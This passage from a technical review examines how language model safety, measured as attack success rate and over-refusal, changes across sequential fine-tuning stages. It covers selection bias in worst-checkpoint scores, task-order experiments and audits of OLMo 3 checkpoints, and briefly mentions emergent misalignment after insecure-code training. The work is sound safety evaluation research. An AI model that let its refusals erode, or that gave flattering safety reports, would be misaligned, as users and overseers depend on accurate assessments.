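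Each cell's ASR is an average over prompts, so even the worst-checkpoint score can miss a rare and very dangerous answer. Such rare failures will happen at billions of queries a day, and no summary over stages and seeds can measure them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead estimates the probability of a harmful response to a single prompt. Its method samples from a deliberately unsafe variant of the model, where harmful responses are more common, and reweights the results to fit the original model.

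### Twelve identical checkpoints

The main statistical objection to the maximum is that noise makes it too high. Chance affects every measured ASR, and it probably raised the highest of many measurements more than the rest.

Suppose a team tests 12 checkpoints on 100 prompts each, every checkpoint has a true ASR of exactly 5%, and the errors are independent. The number of harmful responses from one checkpoint follows a binomial distribution. Let F(y) be the probability that this number is y or less. For the highest of K counts to be y or less, all K of them must be, which has probability F(y)^K. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) uses this formula for the best of several training runs, and *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) works out the version for discrete values. The expected highest count is then

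Σ (1 − F(y)^K), summed over y = 0, 1, 2, …

For 12 checkpoints this comes to 8.8, so the team should expect to report a worst-checkpoint ASR of about 9%, almost twice the true rate, even though no checkpoint is worse than any other. In 29% of such experiments, the team would report 10% or more.

The overstatement grows with the number of checkpoints. The expected maximum is 7.3% for 4 checkpoints and 10.5% for 54, the full grid of three tasks, six orderings and three seeds. A team that tests more often therefore looks less safe, which gives it a reason to test less. Using more prompts greatly reduces the overstatement. With 520 prompts per checkpoint, the expected maximum for 12 checkpoints drops to about 6.6%.

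van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that the maximum of unbiased estimates is never too low on average. The average error is zero only if every option with the largest true value always gets the highest score. When several options tie, as the 12 identical checkpoints do, noise nearly always separates them and the maximum comes out too high. The paper also quotes an upper limit on the bias that holds for any distribution. For the 12 checkpoints that limit is 7.2 points, compared with the actual 3.8. Unfortunately there is no perfect repair. For most families of distributions, no estimator of the largest mean is unbiased in every case, because the maximum has a sharp corner where two options tie and the data can't reveal exactly where that corner is.

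The example is probably too pessimistic because it assumes that the checkpoints' errors are independent. Teams nearly always test every checkpoint on the same prompts, so an unusually hard list raises all the scores together and doesn't make one checkpoint stand out. If the checkpoints share half of the error variance, the overstatement falls from 3.8 points to about 2.7. If a team cares only about its fixed list of prompts and always takes the model's most likely answer, there is no sampling error, and only the judge's mistakes can make the measured maximum wrong.

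The bias is also small compared with some of the differences in published work. In the study by Bach's team, at least one O-LoRA checkpoint had an ASR of about 54% or more on 520 prompts. The standard error there is about 2 points, so chance variation among 12 cells can't produce that result from a true rate of 23%.

### The best checkpoint looks too good

Picking the lowest score causes the same error in the other direction. Among the 12 identical checkpoints, the expected lowest ASR is 1.8%. A team that chose that checkpoint and published its score would report less than half the true rate.

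Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small selection set. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions not used for selection. The final selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on those 600 questions when the selection set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. With 16 selection questions, the scores from two existing prompt optimization tools, GEPA and MIPROv2, were too high by 26 and 7 points.

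Most safety benchmarks have more than 16 prompts, and few teams make dozens of selections on the same list, so the errors in safety scores are probably smaller. A maximum that is too high may lead to some unnecessary testing or an unfair comparison, but a company that relies on a minimum that is too low may release a model that is less safe than it thinks.

### Correcting the worst score

The simplest correction is to retest the worst checkpoint on new prompts and report that result. Luck in the original test doesn't affect the retest, so the new score is an unbiased estimate for that checkpoint. The retest needs new prompts as well as new responses, because part of the luck may come from the choice of prompts. Since most benchmarks are fixed lists, a team would usually split the list in half, find the worst checkpoint with one half and measure it with the other.

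The retest can still understate the true maximum, because the team may have picked the wrong checkpoint. If one checkpoint has a true ASR of 10% and another 5%, testing each on 100 prompts will rank them wrongly about 9% of the time. In those cases the retest measures the safer model, so the average across all retests is about half a point below 10%. Van Hasselt proves that split-sample estimates of a maximum are never too high on average, and that they sometimes introduce a larger error than the one they are meant to fix. The paper cites a classifier with a true error rate of 50%. Taking the best score among many settings gave an estimate of 41.7%, and the split-sample method gave 54.2%.

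*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates two errors in a reported score. It studies companies that run an experiment and adopt the best-performing option, but the definitions also apply to the worst checkpoint. The "global" error is the reported score minus the true value of the most extreme option. The "selective" error is the reported score minus the true value of the option the team picked. Retesting the picked checkpoint removes the selective error on average, which is what someone about to use or withdraw it needs. It doesn't remove the global error, which matters for a claim about the whole grid. A small retest is also imprecise. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions removed the average bias from a reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

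Simultaneous confidence intervals need no new data. The team widens every interval so that all of them contain the true values at once in 95% of experiments. With 12 independent checkpoints, each interval has to hold with probability 0.95^(1/12), or 99.6%, which means using 2.86 standard errors instead of 1.96. Suppose the team uses Wilson intervals, a standard type that works better at low rates than the plain formula. For the 12 identical checkpoints, the ordinary 95% interval around the highest score misses the true 5% in 29% of experiments, while the wider interval misses it in 5%. The wider interval is also less precise. For 10 harmful responses out of 100, it runs from 4.2% to 21.8%, compared with 5.5% to 17.4% for the ordinary one.

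A developer who only wants to state a ceiling on ASR doesn't need to widen the intervals to account for the number of checkpoints. The team can calculate an ordinary 95% upper limit for each checkpoint and report the highest. The limit for the truly worst checkpoint is above its true ASR 95% of the time, and the highest limit is at least as high as that one. The reported ceiling is therefore above every checkpoint's true ASR at least 95% of the time, however many checkpoints there are. Noise and multiple testing are much less of a problem for showing that no checkpoint is bad than for showing that one is.

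Statisticians have also developed intervals for the winning option. A conditional interval accounts for the option having won, but it can become infinitely long when two options are nearly tied. The hybrid method limits its length with simultaneous intervals. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) extends the hybrid method beyond normally distributed data, which could help with counts of harmful responses. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the hybrid interval stays wider than an ordinary one even when the winner is obvious. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, hybrid intervals were too wide, and no method was best for every purpose. Splitting the data and averaging over both halves worked best when the options were nearly equal, and the uncorrected score worked best when the differences were large.

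Shrinkage pulls each score toward the overall mean by an amount that depends on the noise:

corrected score = a × (measured score) + (1 − a) × (overall mean), with a = V/(V + SE²),

where V is the estimated variance of the true scores and SE is the standard error of the measured one. For identical checkpoints V is close to zero, and every score moves nearly all the way to the mean. In the example with ASRs of 4%, 38%, 9% and 5%, tested on 100 prompts each, a is about 0.91 for the highest score, so 38% becomes 36%. Hu and Tang tried a version of this on their rewritten instructions. With 16 questions, the winners' average advantage was 5.0 points too high before shrinkage and within 0.6 points of the true figure afterward. Shrinkage is less attractive for a short training sequence, because a handful of checkpoints gives a poor estimate of V. It can also pull a genuinely bad checkpoint too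 far toward the others, which is the wrong direction for a safety report.

A tail average is steadier than a maximum but has the same kind of bias. For the 12 identical checkpoints, the expected average of the worst three is 7.7%, compared with 8.8% for the worst one.

Noise also inflates measures of spread. It alone produces an expected gap of 7 points between the highest and lowest of those 12 scores. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, analyzed the same problem for classifiers whose accuracy differs between groups of people. They showed that the variance of measured scores equals the variance of the true scores plus the average squared standard error, so researchers can subtract the second part. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, adds more noise and needs a further correction. On a real income dataset, group differences that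 had looked statistically significant no longer did after these corrections. A team could run the same check before claiming that safety varies between stages.

### Worst-case accuracy in continual learning

Researchers in continual learning, who train models on one task after another, faced the question of averages and minimums before safety researchers did. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested image classifiers after every training update, whereas most studies tested them only at the end of each task. They found that accuracy on old tasks often collapsed as a new task began and then partly recovered, which they called the stability gap.

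They proposed two measures of it. After k tasks, with A(i, n) as the accuracy on task i after update n,

min-ACC = average over the k − 1 earlier tasks of the lowest A(i, n) since the model learned task i,

WC-ACC = (1/k) × (current accuracy on task k) + (1 − 1/k) × min-ACC.

On 100 image classes split into 20 tasks, a model that rehearsed stored examples of old tasks ended with an average accuracy of 32.9%. Its WC-ACC was 4.1% and its min-ACC was 0.5%, so at some point it had almost completely forgotten nearly every old task. In another experiment, the team rotated images of handwritten digits by a larger angle from task to task. Going from the smallest to the largest rotation lowered final average accuracy by 6.6 points and min-ACC by 25.1 points.

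Both the frequency and the size of the tests affected the worst-case figures. On a simpler series of digit tasks, min-ACC was 73.0% with a test after every update and 91.3% with a test every 100 updates, because the sparser tests missed real drops. Small test sets made the drops look bigger, very likely because of the selection bias described above. On the 20-task series, the largest fall within 100 updates was 71.6 points with 100 test images per task, 64.6 with 1,000 and 64.2 with the full test set. A worst-case score therefore means little unless the number of checkpoints and the number of prompts are reported with it.

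Safety, too, can be much worse at one checkpoint than at the ones before and after it, and tests at the end of each task can miss the worst moment. But the sharpest drops in these experiments lasted only a few updates, and hardly anyone saves or releases a model from the middle of one. The checkpoints at the ends of stages therefore matter more for released language models.

The explanation for the recovery may not carry over either. When a new task begins, the model already fits the stored examples well, so they produce almost no corrective signal until accuracy on them falls, after which training on them restores it. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless tasks includes no refusals to rehearse, so this mechanism gives no reason to expect lost refusals to return.

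Min-ACC averages each task's lowest accuracy, and those lows may come from different moments, so the result may not match the model at any point in training. A safety report should not combine the worst fraud score from one checkpoint with the worst cybercrime score from another. Its worst-checkpoint score should belong to a checkpoint that someone can load and test. A later study, *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024), kept both measures and added the largest drop during a new task as a share of the starting accuracy. This relative drop is easier to adapt to safety. If the share of harmful prompts without a harmful response falls from 96% to 62%, the relative drop is 34/96, or 35%.

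### Reliability in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, results vary notoriously from run to run. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed measuring dispersion and risk separately. For dispersion they used the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For risk they used the tail average, under its other name of conditional value at risk:

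CVaR = E[X | X ≤ q], where q is the α-quantile of X and low values are bad.

They applied both of these across time within a run, across runs, and across repeated trials of a finished program. For risk over time, they took the tail average of the changes from one test to the next and of the drawdown, which is the fall from the highest score so far. For ASR, where lower is better, the drawdown is the current score minus the lowest earlier one. In the first seed of the example, it is 34 points after the second stage and 1 point after the fourth.

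Chan and colleagues compared five algorithms on simulated movement tasks, with 30 training runs for each task. SAC and TD3 had similar median performance, the best of the five, but SAC was more reliable on every measure during training. Both were relatively unreliable after training. On 60 Atari games, Rainbow had a clearly better median than IQN, but IQN scored better on many of the reliability measures. So typical performance was a poor guide to reliability, and reliability during training didn't guarantee reliability afterwards. The measures are still in use, for example in *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026).

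For safety scores, the most useful distinction is between time and runs. Training runs with different seeds are interchangeable, so a tail average over them estimates the expected result in the unluckiest fraction of runs. This estimate needs enough runs, however. With the five runs per game in the Atari data, any tail of a fifth or less is just the worst run. Stages aren't interchangeable, so a tail average that pools stages with seeds doesn't estimate the same thing.

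Other choices by Chan and colleagues suit reinforcement learning better than safety. They divide their measures by each algorithm's range of performance and then rank the algorithms, which is sensible when every game has its own scoring system. But a safety limit is usually absolute, and the safest of five methods may still be too dangerous to release. Chan and colleagues also warn that drawdown comparisons are valid only when everyone tests equally often. The same condition applies to the worst-checkpoint score.

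A team with several seeds can take the maximum over stages within each seed and then average those maximums over seeds. This estimates how bad the worst checkpoint of a new run is likely to be. In the example, the seeds' maximums are 38% and 12%, which average 25%. Averaging over seeds before taking the maximum also gives 25%, but only because both seeds were worst at the second stage. If the second seed had scored 7% at the second stage and 12% at the third, averaging first would give 22.5%, while the average of the maximums would still be 25%.

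## Experiments that measure safety after every fine-tuning stage

Real fine-tuning sequences, like the invented four-task one, sometimes have their worst checkpoint in the middle. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested two models after every task in all six orderings of three tasks. In seven of the 12 sequences, an earlier checkpoint had a higher ASR than the last one. They reported the score at every stage, so readers can recompute the summaries, test which gaps could be due to chance, and compare the effects of task order and seed.

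### Three harmless tasks in six orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on code generation, summaries of German news and science questions, one task at a time, with 5,000 examples per task and three passes over each set. After each task they merged the LoRA matrices into the weights, so the next task began from a model that contained all the earlier training. They then gave every merged model the same 240 HarmBench requests.

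The tasks differ in format, subject and language, but safety also declined without that variety. When the team split the 5,000 code examples into three portions and trained on them one after another, ASR rose by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama.

Both models are small by current standards, the low-rank adapters changed only the attention layers, and the HarmBench prompts are direct requests for harmful content, with no jailbreak. An automated judge labeled every response, and no one checked its labels by hand. Larger models, full fine-tuning or real attacks could give quite different numbers.

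### Twelve sequences, three summaries each

The table gives the ASR in percent under plain fine-tuning, without safety protection. The last two columns are recomputed from the three fine-tuned checkpoints and exclude the starting model.

| Model | Ordering | Start | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 (final) | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | O1: code, summaries, questions | 52.1 | 59.2 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 69.3 | 76.2 |
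| Mistral | O2: questions, summaries, code | 52.1 | 65.4 | 72.9 | 57.9 | 65.4 | 72.9 |
| Mistral | O3: summaries, code, questions | 52.1 | 68.3 | 66.2 | 74.6 | 69.7 | 74.6 |
| Mistral | O4: code, questions, summaries | 52.1 | 59.2 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 69.3 | 75.0 |
| Mistral | O5: summaries, questions, code | 52.1 | 68.3 | 75.8 | 67.1 | 70.4 | 75.8 |
| Mistral | O6: questions, code, summaries | 52.1 | 65.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 63.5 | 65.4 |
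| Llama | O1: code, summaries, questions | 5.8 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 43.3 | 34.7 | 43.3 |
| Llama | O2: questions, summaries, code | 5.8 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 19.6 | 17.4 | 22.1 |
| Llama | O3: summaries, code, questions | 5.8 | 28.7 | 30.4 | 52.1 | 37.1 | 52.1 |
| Llama | O4: code, questions, summaries | 5.8 | 30.4 | 34.6 | 33.8 | 32.9 | 34.6 |
| Llama | O5: summaries, questions, code | 5.8 | 28.7 | 38.8 | 24.6 | 30.7 | 38.8 |
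| Llama | O6: questions, code, summaries | 5.8 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 27.9 | 20.1 | 27.9 |

Every sequence ended with a higher ASR than its starting model. The average final score was 68.7% on Mistral and 33.5% on Llama.

For ordering O5 on Llama, the final score is 24.6%, the mean is 30.7% and the worst is 38.8%. Reporting only the final score would omit a checkpoint that complied with 34 more of the 240 requests than the final one did.

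Reporting the worst score instead of the final one also affects which ordering looks safest. O5 has the second-lowest final ASR of the six Llama orderings, but the fourth-lowest worst score. On Mistral, O2 has the lowest final ASR by a clear margin, at 57.9%, but it reached 72.9% one stage earlier. Five of the six Mistral orderings produced a checkpoint with an ASR between 72.9% and 76.2%. So for a company that might release any of its checkpoints, the order of tasks mattered less on Mistral than the final scores suggest.

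Because orderings with the same first task share a checkpoint, each model's 18 entries come from 15 distinct checkpoints. Counting each checkpoint once raises the grid average slightly, from 67.9% to 68.7% on Mistral and from 28.8% to 29.9% on Llama. But an unlucky score at a shared checkpoint affects two rows, so the six orderings are not independent experiments.

### Which of the gaps could be chance

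The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so some of the seven gaps between the worst and the last checkpoint may be due to chance. The next table shows the results of the standard test for two proportions for each gap. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both checkpoints had the same true ASR.

| Sequence | Worst ASR (%) | Final ASR (%) | Difference in harmful responses | p-value |
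|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral O2 | 72.9 | 57.9 | 36 | below 0.001 |
| Mistral O5 | 75.8 | 67.1 | 21 | 0.03 |
| Mistral O6 | 65.4 | 62.5 | 7 | 0.51 |
| Mistral O4 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Llama O5 | 38.8 | 24.6 | 34 | below 0.001 |
| Llama O2 | 22.1 | 19.6 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Llama O4 | 34.6 | 33.8 | 2 | 0.85 |

Four of the seven gaps are well within sampling error. The other three need a stricter significance threshold than 0.05, because each of the 12 sequences has two earlier checkpoints to compare with its last one, which makes 24 possible comparisons. Mistral O2 and Llama O5 have p-values below the corrected threshold of about 0.002 (0.05 divided by 24), but Mistral O5 does not.

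This test treats the two sets of responses as independent, although both checkpoints answered the same prompts. A paired test, which counts only the prompts where the two checkpoints differ, would probably be more sensitive. It still couldn't make the two O4 gaps significant, because they are only three prompts and two prompts. The gap of seven prompts on Mistral O6 would be significant at the 0.05 level only if at most one prompt had changed in the opposite direction, and the gap of six on Llama O2 only if none had. So few opposite changes seem unlikely after another full round of training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado released the individual responses and the judge's labels, so anyone can run the paired test.

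The smaller gap on Mistral O5 is probably real as well, because ASR fell during the last stage on both models in both orderings that end with code, O2 and O5. The falls ranged from 2.5 to 15 points.

The fall is harder to interpret from ASR alone. The model may have started refusing again, or the code training may have made it worse at writing the kind of answer that the judge counts as harmful.

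### Task order compared with the seed

Earlier work found that order matters in shorter sequences. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained models on one safety task and one general-ability task. The models forgot more of the first task when it was the safety task, while general ability largely survived later safety training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado extend the question to models that their makers had already safety-trained, and to three tasks unrelated to safety.

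Final ASR ranged from 57.9% to 76.2% across the six Mistral orderings (standard deviation 7.4 points) and from 19.6% to 52.1% across the Llama ones (standard deviation 12.2 points). To see how much of this variation the seed could explain, the team repeated O1 with two more seeds. The three final scores averaged 75.3% on Mistral (standard deviation 1.3 points) and 41.0% on Llama (standard deviation 2.5 points).

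The spread between orderings is about five times the spread between seeds. Three runs give only a rough idea of seed variation, but if order made no difference, a ratio this large would occur about 3% of the time for Mistral and 4% for Llama, assuming normally distributed scores. The spread between orderings also includes some seed variation, because each ordering had one seed in the main comparison. Subtracting that variation changes the spread little, leaving 7.3 and 11.9 points.

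The last task accounts for much of the difference. On Mistral, sequences that ended with questions had an average final ASR of 75.4%, compared with 68.1% for summaries and 62.5% for code. With a different seed the ranking was the same, but the averages were closer together, at 74.8%, 70.6% and 66.9%. The ranking therefore seems more dependable than the size of the differences.

The effect also depends on the prompts. For Llama, the standard deviation across orderings was 12.2 points on HarmBench but only 4.6 on AdvBench and 5.1 on OR-Bench's harmful prompts. A third model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, was much safer throughout, but its ASR rose from 2.1% at the start to between 5.8% and 15.4% at the end, depending on the order.

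Guo and colleagues found almost the opposite with medicine, law and code, where safety scores varied less across orderings than across seeds. With standard LoRA, the standard deviation was 1.6 points across the six orderings and 2.0 to 2.5 points across the five seeds of a single ordering. With their own method, it was 0.5 across orderings and about 1 across seeds. They write that orderings ending with code tend to be slightly less safe, but in their table the two orderings that end with medicine have the lowest scores for both methods, and differences that small could easily be noise.

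Guo and colleagues' composite score may explain part of the disagreement, because refusals count for only a third of it. If all the variation between orderings came from refusals, 1.6 points on the composite would be 4.8 points of refusals, which is closer to the other study's result but still lower. The different tasks may explain the rest. Order also mattered in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, which used yet another set of tasks. Moving reading comprehension from last place to second raised O-LoRA's ASR on Llama-3.1 from 1.2% to 4.0% and roughly doubled the ASR of the random-selection baseline. A team can't assume from another team's results that order is harmless for its own tasks.

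### Why the same task does more damage at the end

Llama's ASR after training on science questions was 10.4% when that was the first task and averaged 47.7% when it was the last. The next table gives the ASR immediately after each task, by the task's position in the sequence. The figures for the second and last positions are each averages of two checkpoints.

| Task just completed | Llama: first | Second | Last | Mistral: first | Second | Last |
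|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 30.4 | 26.3 | 22.1 | 59.2 | 64.4 | 62.5 |
| Summaries | 28.7 | 26.3 | 30.8 | 68.3 | 72.7 | 68.1 |
| Questions | 10.4 | 36.7 | 47.7 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 75.4 |

About two-thirds of the difference between 10.4% and 47.7% was there before the question stage began. In both sequences that end with questions, the code and summary stages had already brought Llama to 30.4%. The question stage then added 12.9 points in one sequence and 21.7 in the other, compared with 4.6 points when it came first. This larger rise accounts for the rest of the difference.

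Even the larger rise may partly reflect the model's starting rate. Multiplying the odds of a harmful response (the number of harmful responses divided by the number of others) by the same amount adds fewer percentage points to a compliance rate of 6% than to one of 30%. The question stage multiplied Llama's odds by 1.9 when it came first, and by 1.7 and 2.5 when it came last, so by this measure its effect was roughly the same in both positions. The 1.9 is imprecise because it comes from 14 harmful responses before the stage and 25 after it, and the true value could be anywhere from about 1 to 3.7.

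After a code stage, Llama's ASR was always between 19.6% and 30.4%, although it had ranged from 5.8% to 38.8% beforehand. After a summary stage, it was between 22.1% and 33.8%. Each of these tasks seems to move ASR toward a particular level, while questions raise it from any starting point. That would explain why orderings that end with questions finish highest. This pattern comes from a small table with one seed and needs testing on other tasks.

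Ruellan and Benavides-Prado conclude only that the effect of the question task depends on the training before it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a possible mechanism in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B while fine-tuning it on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples. They defined a "danger direction" as the change in a model's weights after fine-tuning on harmful data, then measured how far the harmless training moved the weights in that direction. The weights moved quickly early in the run, but a safety score from a reward model fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the movement slowed, yet the score dropped below 1.

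If a model can tolerate some movement before its refusals weaken, earlier tasks may use up most of that tolerance, so the visible damage appears only after the last task. This fits the results for the question task but not for code, which raised Llama's ASR by 24.6 points when it came first and lowered it when it came last. Accumulated movement might be part of the explanation, but the kind of data in the latest stage also matters. Measuring the movement after each stage in all six orderings would help settle this.

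### Replay lowers ASR and raises over-refusal

To protect safety, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 350 harmful and 150 harmless prompts to every task. Replay trained the model to refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones helpfully. Distillation only kept the model's outputs close to the starting model's, and a third version combined both methods. The table gives final scores in percent, averaged over orderings O1 to O3. Over-refusal was measured on 500 hard harmless prompts from OR-Bench.

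| Training | Mistral ASR | Mistral over-refusal | Llama ASR | Llama over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Replay of the responses | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Plain fine-tuning made Llama more willing to answer everything. Its over-refusal fell by about 61 points while its ASR rose by about 33.

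Distillation mostly preserved the starting model's behavior, so its value depends on that model. It kept Llama's low ASR and very high over-refusal, and it left Mistral complying with nearly half of the harmful requests. Replaying the responses nearly eliminated harmful compliance on both models. On Llama, the resulting increase in over-refusal hardly shows in the table because the model already refused most of the hard prompts, but on XSTest, an easier set of harmless prompts, over-refusal rose from 4.8% to 24.9%. Combining the two methods lowered it to 10.5%.

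A different mix of examples can reduce over-refusal. In the two Mistral orderings where the team tried equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, over-refusal was 11 to 15 points lower, but the attack success rate (ASR) was 1 to 6 points higher.

Replay also made the final ASR nearly independent of task order. Across all six orderings, the combined method ended with an ASR of 6.2% to 8.8% on Mistral and 0.8% to 2.1% on Llama. Over-refusal still varied on Mistral, from 56.0% to 67.8%.

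However, the team measured over-refusal only at the start and at the end. The results would look the same whether the model changed gradually or refused nearly all harmless prompts after the second task and then partly recovered. The worst checkpoint for harmful compliance can be in the middle, and this experiment doesn't rule out the same for over-refusal.

### Between the ends of stages

Each stage in the plain fine-tuning runs had 936 weight updates, and the team tested the model only after the stage's last update. Other experiments that saved checkpoints during a single run found mixed evidence on whether safety is lowest before the end.

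*Safety Offset Learning* inserted words that tend to trigger refusals into ordinary instructions and kept the original harmless answers, so that the model learned to answer prompts it would otherwise have refused. When the words were at the end of each instruction, harmful compliance in Llama-3.2-3B rose early in training, then fell most of the way back to its starting level by step 300. When they were scattered through the instruction, it fell back only partly. The study's explanation is that the model can learn to ignore words in a fixed position, whereas scattered words force a more general change in when it refuses.

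Longer runs showed similar peaks. These runs mixed ordinary instructions with ones that had been completely rewritten to make refusal more likely. At intermediate proportions of rewritten instructions, harmful compliance rose sharply, then partly fell before the run ended. After 1,000 steps, ASR was 15% with half the examples rewritten, 30% with 70% rewritten and 94% with all rewritten. ASR in this study is the share of responses without a standard refusal phrase, so it can count harmless nonsense as a successful attack.

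These peaks occur partway through a stage, so a test at the end of the stage would miss them. But the training data were designed to weaken refusals. After 1,000 steps on ordinary Alpaca data, the same model was at 4%, close to where it began. The experiments show that such peaks can occur with harmless-looking data, but not how common they are in ordinary fine-tuning.

Over-refusal can also peak partway through a run. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five models on a mixture of 70% ordinary examples and 30% refusals, and tested three checkpoints from each run. For three of the models, over-refusal was clearly highest at the middle checkpoint.

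| Model | Early checkpoint | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar-1-9B | 13.2% | 19.5% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.1% | 42.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1% | 39.8% | 32.6% |

With 10,823 harmless prompts, sampling error is below one point, so the choice of prompts can't explain these rises and falls. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-3B, leveled off after the middle checkpoint, and the fifth, ALLaM, improved steadily from 39.9% to 19.5%. Refusal of harmful prompts changed much less.

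Over-refusal can also change within a few training steps. When Zbib and colleagues trained Llama on refusals alone, the model refused 26.5% of harmless prompts after five steps and 100% after ten. Their mixed training resembles replay more than plain fine-tuning does, so the lack of intermediate over-refusal scores in the replay experiment is more of a concern.

Other runs got worse toward the end. Wang and colleagues followed a Qwen3-8B model that lost most of its safety late in training. Fraser and colleagues tested models after each pass over the Dolly data and found that Mistral's harmful answers became more toxic with fine-tuning. In cases like these, the end of the stage is the right place to look for the worst score.

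*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) presents this late decline as a reason to stop training early. The researchers trained models to write insecure code, saving a checkpoint every five steps of a 40-step run. Such training can lead to emergent misalignment, which is bad behavior on subjects far removed from the training data. Safe checkpoints typically fell between steps 8 and 24, and on average the models had completed 93% of their learning on the coding task before emergent misalignment appeared. In five of the seven combinations of model and seed that developed it, stopping early avoided it entirely while keeping at least 90% of task performance.

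A team that follows this advice releases a checkpoint from the middle of a stage. It has to test that checkpoint directly, because the checkpoint's safety score can fall outside the range between the scores at the start and end of the stage.

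## Released models: audits of their training stages and what developers disclose

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained their sequences in every order. The developer of a released model usually runs each stage only once, at far greater cost and with much more varied data. Tests of released checkpoints therefore show how safety changes in real training pipelines, but not whether a second run would give the same result. Outsiders are also limited to testing the checkpoints that the developer chooses to publish.

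### Twelve OLMo 3 checkpoints

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve released checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. These were the base model, three stages of the Instruct branch (which answers directly), three stages of the Think branch (which reasons at length first), and five "RL-Zero" models, which the developers made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

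Each checkpoint answered 436 of SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts once (a loading error dropped the other four), along with 1,200 public prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that covers twelve kinds of hazard. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled the final answers as safe or unsafe, so the "unsafe rate" in this audit is an ASR. The team also ran SORRY-Bench's own judge, a 7-billion-parameter model that counts far more responses as fulfilling the request. All figures in the table are percentages.

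| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench, its own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 | 55.4 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 | 14.2 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3 | 8.9 | 24.9 |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9 | 9.8 | 24.1 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2 | 18.2 | 46.3 |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 15.3 | 34.6 |
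| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1 | 39.2 | 44.1 |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7 | 32.8 | 47.3 |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3 | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| RL-Zero, general | 55.7 | 59.3 | 89.0 |
| RL-Zero, mixed | 20.2 | 25.8 | 37.2 |

Both branches ended up much safer than the base model, and nearly all of that improvement was already there after SFT. Preference training then raised ASR in both branches on both benchmarks. Reinforcement learning lowered ASR in both branches on SORRY-Bench, but only in Think on AILuminate.

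In the Instruct branch, the first checkpoint after the base model has the lowest ASR on both benchmarks, and the final checkpoint's ASR on AILuminate is twice as high. In the Think branch, the worst checkpoint after the base model is the middle one, the preference-trained model, which scored 12.2% and 18.2%. It is just as easy to download as the final model, but someone who read only the final model's scores, 7.6% and 15.3%, would not know that it did worse.

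Including the base model in a worst-checkpoint score would give 39.0% on SORRY-Bench for either branch, which would hide the effect of preference training. Base models haven't been trained to refuse, so it makes more sense to list them separately and take the maximum over the later stages.

Both benchmarks contain only harmful requests, so they don't measure how often a model refuses harmless ones. The Instruct model may have refused more harmless requests after SFT than it did later. If so, part of the later rise in ASR came with a gain in usefulness. Over-refusal rates for the same checkpoints would show whether this happened.

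### Which changes exceed sampling error

Latif and colleagues statistically compared only one pair of OLMo checkpoints, the final Think and final Instruct models. Think's ASR was 3.7 points higher on SORRY-Bench (95% interval 1.2 to 6.2) and 5.6 points higher on AILuminate (3.7 to 7.5). Readers can test changes between stages themselves by applying the ordinary two-proportion test to the printed rates and prompt counts.

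| Change | SORRY-Bench, points | p-value | AILuminate, points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, SFT to DPO | +2.3 | 0.09 | +4.1 | below 0.001 |
| Instruct, DPO to reinforcement learning | −1.4 | 0.33 | +0.9 | 0.48 |
| Instruct, SFT to reinforcement learning | +0.9 | 0.46 | +5.0 | below 0.001 |
| Think, SFT to DPO | +3.3 | 0.12 | +4.4 | below 0.004 |
| Think, DPO to reinforcement learning | −4.6 | 0.02 | −2.9 | 0.06 |
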